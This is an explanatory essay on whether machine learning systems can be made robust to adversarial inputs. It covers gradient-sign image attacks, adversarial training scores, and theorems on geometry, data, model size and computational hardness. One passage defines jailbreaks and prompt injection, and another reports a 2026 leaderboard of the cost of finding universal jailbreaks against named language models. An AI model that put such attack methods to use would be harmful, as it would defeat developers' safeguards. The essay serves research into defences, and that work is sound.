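# Could a conceptual breakthrough make AI systems robust to adversarial inputs?

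## What adversarial inputs are and what solving the problem could mean

An adversarial input is one that someone finds by searching for ways to make a machine learning system fail. The system may be an image classifier, a malware detector, a Go program or a chatbot, and it may perform very well on ordinary inputs. Developers measure that performance on test examples from the same source as the training data, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to that source. Researchers have studied this weakness in neural networks since 2013, and their defences have reduced it but not eliminated it. More work of the same kind may eliminate it, or a new idea may be needed, in which case it helps to know what that idea would have to achieve.

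High average scores can hide a fatal flaw. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails once in a billion trials. Someone who tests it on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so it will almost certainly look identical to a system that never fails. But an attacker deliberately searches for failures. Goodfellow pointed out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a keynote on the security of deep learning, that finding one is enough, because the attacker can then send the same input every time. The search is useful to defenders too, because a system that a capable attacker can't break probably won't fail by chance either.

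### How an attack on an image works

The best-known adversarial input is an altered photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to the photograph and gave the result to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the picture. The two images look the same to a person. The pattern changed each colour value by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

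Finding such a pattern takes one calculation. During training, a procedure works out how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and does the reverse to the pixels:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

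Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the weights and *L* the loss. The gradient, ∇ₓ*L*, gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, up or down, so every value moves by exactly ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can matter using a single unit that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the image has *n* numbers and the weights have average size *m*, an attacker who pushes every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by ε*mn*. This change grows with the size of the image, even though the limit on each number stays fixed. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). With weights of size 0.1 and an ε of 8/255 (about 0.03), the total shifts by 9.6.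 Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift it by less than 0.2.

Random noise is a poor defence for the same reason. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise added, the networks still misread 86% to 90% of attacked digits, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise. The arithmetic shows how small changes add up, but it doesn't explain why networks learn weights that are so easy to exploit.

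The panda image is an adversarial example in the usual narrow sense, meaning an ordinary input that has been changed slightly and that a model gets wrong where a person would not. Researchers normally set a numerical limit on the size of the change, and they call a change within that limit a norm-bounded perturbation. The most common measure of size for images is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file.

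Researchers limit how much an attacker can change an image mostly so that they know the correct label for the result. People can't label every image an attacker might invent, so researchers assume that any image close enough to a labelled photograph keeps its label. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the changes are supposed to be invisible. He says the limit should be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows.

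A limit of this kind is part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because, without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

### Adversarial training and how researchers score it

The most widely studied defence trains the model on attacked inputs, generated afresh as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this adversarial training its standard form:

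$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding, for an image *x* with label *y*, the perturbation δ that raises the loss most within the set *S* allowed by the threat model. The outer minimization is the defender's problem of finding weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data distribution *D*. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it changes the images over several gradient steps to raise the loss, pulling any value that goes past the limit back to it (projected gradient descent). Then it updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels.

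If the worst-case loss were nearly zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the model. But that loss is an inner maximum, which researchers usually can't compute exactly. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The similar losses are decent evidence for this, but the researchers conceded that much worse perturbations might exist in isolated spots.

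Researchers describe a defended model with two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest allowed attack. Researchers can only run the attacks they know, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than the reported figure. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% when the attacker took one gradient step, 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. A network of the same kind with ordinary training had 95.2% clean accuracy.

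*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects later results, up to 2024, from the public leaderboard RobustBench. At the same 8/255 limit, the most robust CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is about 30 points higher than in 2017, even though the attacks are tougher. The model still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under changes that rarely mislead a person.

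The best undefended model gets 99.5% of clean images right, so robustness seems to lower clean accuracy by about six points. Some of that drop may come from older network designs. The 98 defended models at this limit average 12.0 points below the best undefended model, but the average gap shrinks to 7.6 points when Bunzel compares each model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design.

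Goodfellow proposed deciding whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on unattacked inputs by considering what share of inputs will come from attackers. On Bunzel's figures, the robust model is more accurate overall once attackers supply more than about 7% of the inputs, assuming the undefended model fails on every attacked image.

Language models also face two other kinds of adversarial input. A jailbreak makes the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Neither has a natural counterpart to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. A jailbreak can be a paragraph of any length on any subject, and its success depends on how the model responds.

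### The claim that systems are exploitable by default

In March 2023 FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit that Adam Gleave co-founded and runs, published one of the strongest statements of the pessimistic view, the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. FAR.AI's best guess was that an attacker with moderate resources could exploit every machine learning system then performing a non-trivial task. The qualifier "non-trivial" is needed because a tic-tac-toe program that searches the whole game has nothing to exploit.

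The case for it rests mostly on the track record of defences. Image classifiers were still vulnerable after nearly a decade of work on defences, and researchers had found similar failures in language models, robot controllers and even Go programs that play better than any human. The essay sorts defences into those that attackers had broken and those that nobody had yet tried hard to break. It also compares machine learning with ordinary software. Major operating systems almost certainly contain serious flaws, but most attackers can't find one, whereas exploiting a learned system was often easy.

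The claim is fairly persuasive as an induction from many failures. The sorting of defences is weaker than it looks, because any defence that survives can be classed as one that people have "not tried hard enough" to break. A defence would count against the claim if skilled people attacked it for a long time, with full knowledge of it and a reward for success, and still couldn't break it.

The claim also depends on when it is made. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading language models under identical conditions, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of them held. According to the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. They were looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters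 of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the search cost more than $14,200 and found none.

These were basic attacks that anyone could look up, and FAR.AI warns that resisting them doesn't make a model secure. A determined attacker with new methods might well do better, so the 2023 claim could still be true as worded. But the remark that exploitation is often easy no longer fits every leading model.

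### Three meanings of "solved"

People who disagree about whether anyone will solve the problem are sometimes talking about different problems.

The narrowest goal is a model that makes no errors within a norm bound. For Mądry and colleagues, a model whose worst-case loss is close to zero is perfectly robust to the attacks that the threat model specifies, and only to those. The goal's great merit is that it is exact, so a claim to have reached it can be disproved. Goodfellow nevertheless called the norm-bounded setting a "toy game", good for basic research and irrelevant to most practical security. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, similarly urged researchers to look beyond it. They note that someone who writes malware doesn't need it to resemble a particular harmless program, as long as the detector misses it. Carlini and colleagues defend the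 toy game by arguing that a model that fails at it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That seems right to me, but it makes success within the bound only a necessary step.

A broader goal is a model that makes no errors on any input that a person would judge easily. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with this goal. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or declines to answer. Attackers get the complete model and may submit any image, such as a photograph with altered pixels, a rotated photograph or a strange one they found. An attack succeeds if the human judges all agree on what the image shows and the model confidently gives the other answer. One successful attack breaks the defence, and the first defence to last 90 days wins the main prize. A model may decline to answer any of the attackers'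 images, but it must classify 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly, so it can't win by always declining.

Even with two classes, this requires far more than a norm bound does. Brown and colleagues point out that a model may withstand small changes to every pixel but still fail when someone rotates the image slightly. No list of attacks to train against is ever complete. Checking also takes longer because people have to look at the images.

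FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* uses a third standard, under which the problem is solved when nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The essay describes this as a low bar. The standard could be met even if attackers could permanently trick AI systems into handing over 10% more in every trade, or divert most of a system's resources for a while, provided that the damage isn't permanent and the tricks eventually run out. One of the essay's examples is a self-driving car that circles the block whenever it passes certain stickers on road signs, a flaw that any passenger would notice but that hurts nobody.

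These goals have no simple order of difficulty, and the last is not necessarily the easiest. The car fails the test of human judgement but passes the test of consequences. The reverse can also happen, because some attacks would deceive a person too. A model could handle every easy case correctly and still fall for one of those attacks, with terrible results. The essay notes that people are open to extreme manipulation, and cites cult members who lost their possessions, liberty and sometimes their lives.

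### What would count as a breakthrough

The rise from 45.8% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 is steady improvement. The data set and the 8/255 limit stayed the same, researchers still trained the models on attacked images, and the score rose even though the attacks used to measure it had become stronger. FAR.AI's essay, which gave a 20% chance of a solution before AI transforms the economy, treats gradual progress like this and a sudden algorithmic insight as separate sources of hope. According to the essay, researchers have probably already found the easy insights, but insights are hard to predict. A conceptual breakthrough would change an assumption behind these scores, and there are broadly three candidates.

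One is the definition of the problem. The bird-or-bicycle contest changes it slightly by letting a model decline to answer, so the model doesn't have to be right about every strange image if it can recognise that the image is strange. The order in which attacker and defender move matters even more. Goodfellow observes that a defender who sees the attack first can train on it and usually wins, while a defender who has to commit first faces an extremely difficult task. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest defences that keep adapting after deployment or that compare images from several cameras, and either would change the problem. The danger is that researchers could adopt a new definition without noticing that it leaves out the attackers who made the old problem hard.

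Another candidate is the representation, the features a network learns to extract from its input. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work on naturally occurring data without having learned the concepts behind the labels. If a network instead relied on roughly the features people use to recognize a panda, adding a faint pattern to the image should have little effect on its classification. Such a network should also resist kinds of attack it wasn't trained on, which would be much stronger evidence of robustness than a higher score against familiar attacks.

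The last is the relative difficulty of attack and defence. The precedent in the FAR.AI essay is cryptography, where codebreakers kept pace with new ciphers for decades until designers produced some that have withstood years of public scrutiny. For the same to happen in machine learning, finding flaws would have to take more resources than almost any attacker has, though some flaws could remain.

The cost of attacking a model can also change greatly without any new concept. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak already differed more than a hundredfold between the least and the most robust model, and existing engineering would have prevented the failures of the two weaker models. A high cost is stronger evidence of robustness if it holds against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. Carlini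 and colleagues tell every defender to assume such an attacker.

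## Theorems about geometry and data: when adversarial examples are unavoidable

If every possible classifier had adversarial examples, no breakthrough could produce a robust one. Several theorems come close to proving that every classifier does. Each assumes a rule for how the inputs of each class are distributed in the space of possible inputs, then shows that any classifier for such data has adversarial examples, or that robustness requires lower accuracy, more training examples or a larger model. Researchers disagree mostly about whether natural data fit these assumptions.

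### Rare errors close to almost every input

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) gave neural networks an artificial task with a clear right answer. Each input is a list of 500 numbers representing a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on.

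After training on 50 million points, one network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors by moving points along the inner sphere, so that the right answer never changed. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem explains how errors can be so rare and still so near. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong and *d* the number of dimensions. Whatever the classifier, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

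$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile, the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with the given probability. An error rate of 1% has a quantile of 2.33, and dividing by the square root of 500 gives a distance of about 0.10. Raising the distance to 0.3 takes a quantile of 6.7, which means an error rate near 1 in 100 billion. The classifier would have to make a billion times fewer errors to push them three times farther away.

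The reason is a fact about spheres called an isoperimetric inequality. For a given total area of error, a single round cap centered on a pole keeps the errors farthest from everything else. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface is far from most points. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, because each coordinate of a random point is typically only about 0.045 from zero. Mathematicians call this crowding concentration of measure. A cap covering 1% of that sphere therefore has to extend down to about 0.10 above the equator, which puts it close to nearly every point.

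The bound sets no limit on a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues built a simpler network that adds up weighted squares of the coordinates. With unlimited training data, it reached a perfect solution. With one million examples, it still made no errors on 20 million random test points, but well over half of its 500 coefficients fell outside the range that a perfect solution needs, and the researchers could find adversarial examples. They also started one network at a perfect solution and trained it from there in the ordinary way. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose rapidly, and adversarial examples had appeared after 1,000 steps.

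So the obstacle here was partly the training objective. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) supports this reading. Its method computes features from the distances between data points and, with a modest amount of data, produces a classifier for the same two spheres that is nearly perfect even under attack.

Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar limit applies to classifiers of handwritten digits. Using MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Errors could therefore be about five times farther away than that network's were, so a bound of this kind can't explain why it was so fragile.

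### When even a perfect classifier is vulnerable

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates theorems that depend on a classifier's ordinary errors, as the sphere theorem does, from theorems that hold even for a classifier that makes none. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved a theorem of the second, stronger kind. They treat an image with *d* values between 0 and 1 as a point in a *d*-dimensional cube. Each class has a density, which is higher where its images are more concentrated, and *U* is the maximum of that density. A class spread evenly over the whole cube would have a *U* of 1.

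Take any classifier that assigns no more than half of the cube to the class. In the form in which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the theorem, the probability that the classifier gets a random image from the class wrong, or that an adversarial example lies within distance ε of it, is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

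Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose ten classes divide the cube equally and each spreads evenly over its tenth, so that *U* is 10. Then at least 93% of images are vulnerable at a distance of 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that distance is equivalent to changing every value by fewer than 5 steps out of 255. The proof resembles the one for spheres. In many dimensions, any region that fills half of the cube is within a short distance of almost every other point.

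If the classifier is perfect, the altered image really does belong to another class. The theorem is therefore about classes packed so tightly that a barely visible change can alter the true label. To people, a photograph of a cat doesn't become a photograph of a dog when every pixel value changes by 5 steps, which is good evidence that photographs are not packed this way.

The main exception is concentrated data, and even slight concentration can be enough. If a class fills a box nine tenths as wide as the cube in each of 3,072 directions, its density is more than 10¹⁴⁰, and the formula guarantees nothing even for changes of length 10. The classes can still be vulnerable, however. If ten classes divided that smaller box evenly, they would be about as vulnerable as the ten that divided the whole cube. Vulnerability depends on how far apart the classes are compared with the size of the attack,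 which *U* doesn't measure.

The choice of norm is another gap. For the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 on the change to any single value, the formula gives no useful bound for any value of *U*. Shafahi and colleagues show that the bound can't be tightened much, because some regions of the cube nearly attain it. They also consider letting a classifier answer "don't know" on most of the cube. That would avoid wrong labels, but an attacker could still degrade the classifier's performance by pushing ordinary images into the "don't know" region.

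Having more dimensions does not by itself make adversarial examples harder to avoid. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness, relative to image size, stays the same. Networks with ordinary training were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. With adversarial training, the size of change that the networks could withstand roughly doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts, so the extra weakness of the ordinary networks came from how they were trained.

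CIFAR-10 images have almost the same number of values as MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of the difference to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class. They conclude that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how changes to an image are measured.

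### Accuracy against robustness

Other results concern the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited training examples.

Each input in their model belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted slightly, by η, towards the correct label. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging *d* of them cancels most of the noise. If η is 3/√*d*, which is 0.03 for 10,000 weak features, the average alone gives more than 99% accuracy.

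The attacker may change every feature by 2η, or 0.06 in this example. That is far too little to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it reverses the lean of every weak one. If the strong feature is correct with probability *a* and a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is *q*, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{a}{1-a}\,q$$

When *a* is 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

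The strong feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so when the weak features disagree with the strong one, it must follow the weak features at least four times out of five. The attacker creates the same disagreement on the other 95% of inputs by reversing the weak features. The classifier follows them just as often there, so it classifies at most a fifth of that 95% correctly, or 19% of all inputs.

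*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that, on a stricter definition, the attacker in this model doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The objection is quite strong, because the classifier's "error" is the better answer for the input it received. With the weak features reversed, someone who knew how the data arose, but not that an attacker had interfered, would give odds of more than three million to one that a typical attacked input belonged to the other class.

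Even if the objection is right, a classifier might lose a little accuracy on ordinary images by giving up fragile features. Tsipras and colleagues note that models outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use such features and people ignore them.

The most direct reply uses measurements of real images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images with different labels as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images from different classes are 0.212 apart, while the usual attack changes an image by at most 0.031. Even changing both images by that much would not come close to making them identical. The other three data sets gave similar results once the researchers set aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

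This kind of separation guarantees that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2*r* apart, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves an image by less than *r*, it is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the answer stays correct. Yang and colleagues point out that the data of Tsipras and colleagues don't meet this condition, because the bell curves of the two classes overlap.

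The guarantee covers whole classes, however, and Yang and colleagues could measure only the images in the data sets. They acknowledge this, and argue that close pairs must be rare if none turn up. But samples can look widely separated even when the classes touch. In the sphere experiment, all 10,000 random points were at least 1.25 apart, although the sphere has no gaps. The same would be true if each half of the sphere were a separate class. The better evidence that there is room between classes of photographs is still that small perturbations don't change the class people see.

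In practice, the networks that Yang and colleagues trained lost accuracy on clean images as they gained robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.81% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack, while the most robust of the methods they compared gave 84.46% and 48.58%. Adversarial training generalized poorly, getting about 93% of attacked training images right but only 43.51% of attacked test images. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, raised the most robust method to 84.69% clean and 52.32% robust accuracy.

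Later results favour Yang and colleagues' view that the trade-off comes from current methods. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection is far more accurate under attack than any of these networks, and nearly as accurate on clean images as the one with ordinary training. That doesn't show that the remaining gap can be closed.

### How many examples robustness takes

The large gap between training and test images suggests a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robustness can require many more examples than ordinary accuracy. In their main model, the inputs of two classes form round clouds centred on opposite points, with a lot of random noise. A single example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. Reaching 99% robust accuracy against an attacker who may change each of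 an input's *d* values by up to ε requires a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√*d*, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples *d*, which roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm. When examples are few, an algorithm can infer only a small offset in each value of a class's centre, and the attacker can subtract that offset. Robust accuracy then falls to about 50%. With more examples, the algorithm can infer offsets larger than the attacker is allowed to subtract.

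A robust classifier can still exist under this theorem, which gives the number of examples needed to find one on such data. A second model by Schmidt and colleagues shows how much that number depends on the data. In this model, every value is either +1 or −1, with a slight bias set by the class. Classifiers that weight and add the values again need many examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each value to the nearer of +1 and −1, the rounding removes small changes, and one example is enough.

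MNIST digits are mostly black or white, so they resemble the second model. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding only a rounding step to a network made it nearly as robust to changes of 0.1 as the best method then known. Rounding worked because it matched the structure of the data. Colour photographs have no such obvious structure, but the example shows what a useful idea might look like.

### How large a smooth model has to be

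*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) relates a model's robustness to its size. The paper measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a model gives an image a score of +1 and the label flips at 0, a perturbation shorter than 1/*L* can't flip the label.

Their law covers a model with *p* parameters that fits *n* training examples of *d* values each. Let σ² be the noise level, the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs don't determine. If the model's average squared error on the training set is below σ² by an amount κ, then, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors,

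$$L \gtrsim \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model with about *n* parameters can fit *n* training examples of dimension *d*, but its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √*d*, which is 28 for MNIST. To keep the constant near 1, the model needs about *nd* parameters.

The proof starts with a single smooth function, fixed before the data are drawn. In high dimensions, such a function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match random +1 and −1 labels. For *n* examples, the probability of a match is about e^(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent only about e^*p* meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. Probably none of them fits the labels unless *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*².

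The law depends on three assumptions. The inputs must concentrate in the way that points on a sphere do (or form a mixture of groups that do), the parameters must not be astronomically large, and the labels must contain noise. The noise assumption offers the clearest way to avoid the law. If the inputs fully determined the labels, a small, smooth and perfectly accurate model might exist. Even with noisy labels, developers can stop training once the error reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which this helped. Compressing a large robust network into a small one does not avoid the law, which also applies to the small network.

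Bubeck and Sellke also made what they call a highly speculative estimate for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs. They assumed that its effective dimension, the number of independent ways in which the images vary, is around a hundredth of the 200,000 values in each image. A robust model would then need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks had up to about a billion. But they also cite a measurement that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, smaller than the largest of those networks. They warn that such measurements may not suit the theorem. The estimate depends too heavily on the assumed dimension to be a useful guide to how large a model should be.

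Since then researchers have relaxed the assumptions one at a time:

- *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on parameter size for networks with two layers. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that networks with three layers do need it.
- *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law from numerical outputs to classifiers, which again need on the order of *nd* parameters to combine low training error with stable, confident answers.
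- Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, shows that a weaker form of concentration is enough, and covers models with several outputs and examples that depend on one another.

Dropping the concentration assumption altogether, as *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) does, weakens the law much more. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that one of the resulting bounds, which holds for any data within a limited region, grows only as *n*^(1/*d*). For MNIST, with *n* = 60,000 images and *d* = 784 values per image, that comes to 1.01, which is practically no growth. The strength of the original law therefore comes largely from its assumptions about the data.

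These results all show when a model is too small to be robust, but they don't guarantee that a large one will be. Bubeck and Sellke give an example of a smooth model that stores every training example and places a smooth bump of the right height around each, which takes *n*(*d*+1) parameters. It has a small Lipschitz constant and fits the training set perfectly, but it would be useless in practice because new points in a high-dimensional space nearly always fall outside every bump and get a score of 0.

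### Do natural images satisfy the assumptions?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the concentration theorems on real photographs. They shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of values in each image but not what it showed. As resolution rose, the share of the space that each class occupied shrank exponentially. Under this condition, the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues can become empty. The same condition is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier, according to an earlier theorem by Pal and colleagues.

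In that case the theorems would give no reason to expect more adversarial examples at higher resolution, yet Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks became steadily easier. The pattern held across several network designs, including some hardened against attack. Forcing the network to give one particular wrong answer was only slightly harder than forcing any wrong answer, and the difference narrowed as resolution rose. The predicted weakness therefore appears even when the assumption fails, which suggests that something other than concentration of the data causes much of it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much comes from the data and how much from the design of the networks.

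A network's design can be enough to make it vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) derives them for image networks with random weights, which have not learned from any data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples on its own, and that there may be a robust classifier that current algorithms can't find. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that natural images in a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions, while the images that a standard network confidently assigns to that class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available.

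None of these theorems is known to rule out a robust classifier for natural images. The results on data and model size are the most likely to matter in practice, since robust training generalizes poorly and real labels contain some noise. Yang and colleagues found identical pictures with different labels. But these results only describe how much data or how large a model robustness requires, and those amounts depend on quantities such as effective dimension that nobody can yet measure reliably.

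A breakthrough would require a method that learns class boundaries that follow the narrow regions natural images occupy, using a feasible number of examples and a model large enough to fit those examples smoothly.

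## Theorems about computation: hard problems, and what changing the task makes possible

Even if a robust classifier for photographs exists, and a data set contains enough information to identify it, training might never find it because the search would take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed this as one of four possible reasons why every known classifier has adversarial examples. The others were that no robust classifier exists, that finding one requires too much data, and that researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet. If the search is intractable, a new training method won't help unless the task changes too, and some changes to the task come with guarantees.

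### Tasks where robustness is too hard to learn

Bubeck and colleagues first argued that a shortage of data is probably not the obstacle, under fairly standard assumptions about how the data arise. If one of *N* candidate classifiers is robust, a learner can test them all on the same examples under attack and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of *N*, so 2^*d* candidates, where *d* is the number of values in an input, require on the order of *d* examples. But testing that many candidates would take too long, since 2^*d* is more than 10^924 for a CIFAR-10 image.

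They then constructed a task that has no shortcut for a broad family of algorithms. Each input is a list of *d* numbers that looks like bell-curve noise in almost every direction. Along a few hidden directions, however, the two classes cluster around different, interleaved values, like the teeth of two combs. Anyone who knows these directions can tell the classes apart, even after a moderate perturbation. But the clusters are placed so that the average, spread and many other statistics of each class match those of the noise. There are exponentially many possible sets of directions, and any one statistic that a learner measures can reveal only a tiny fraction of them.

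The last step is to add one more number to each input, which is 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. An ordinary learner quickly learns to classify inputs by this number. But an attacker who can change the number by ρ can make it the same for both classes, and then only the hidden directions distinguish them.

The proof covers "statistical query" algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data. Most known learning algorithms work this way, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. On this task they need exponentially many averages to become robust. The proof doesn't cover methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest neighbour, but Bubeck and colleagues expect them to fail too.

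In a follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) replaced this restriction with a standard cryptographic assumption, so that the result applies to every efficient algorithm. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed that the robust classifier for the follow-up's task runs efficiently only if the attacker changes a small, fixed number of bits. Their own task removes this limitation and is easier to describe.

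Each input starts as a random string. A secret key defines a function that assigns one bit to every string, and without the key nobody can predict that bit better than by guessing. The string comes with the correct bit in one class and the wrong bit in the other. An error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a receiver can repair damage, protects the string and the attached bit. An unprotected bit at the front reveals the class.

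An ordinary learner reads the front bit, which an attacker can erase. Someone with the key can still repair the damage and check the protected bit, even if the attacker flips an eighth of all the bits. Without the key, a learner would have to predict a value that can't be predicted efficiently, so no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing under attack.

Degwekar and colleagues change the construction in two ways. If they replace the keyed function with one that nobody can compute efficiently, no efficient robust classifier exists, however much help the learner gets. In another version, which they consider more natural, the classifier has to tell the messages of a random code from the same messages with every bit flipped. A learner can learn to generate new examples of each class but still can't classify them once an attacker has added noise.

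### Could photographs be like this?

These tasks are artificial, because their designers deliberately hid the robust signal and then added an easy cue for the attacker to erase. Image classifiers may well rely on easy cues, but there is no sign that a panda's shape is hidden the way a secret key hides a bit. Bubeck and colleagues call hardness for natural data the most important open question for their thesis. That question is difficult even to state precisely, because researchers don't agree on a mathematical description of natural images.

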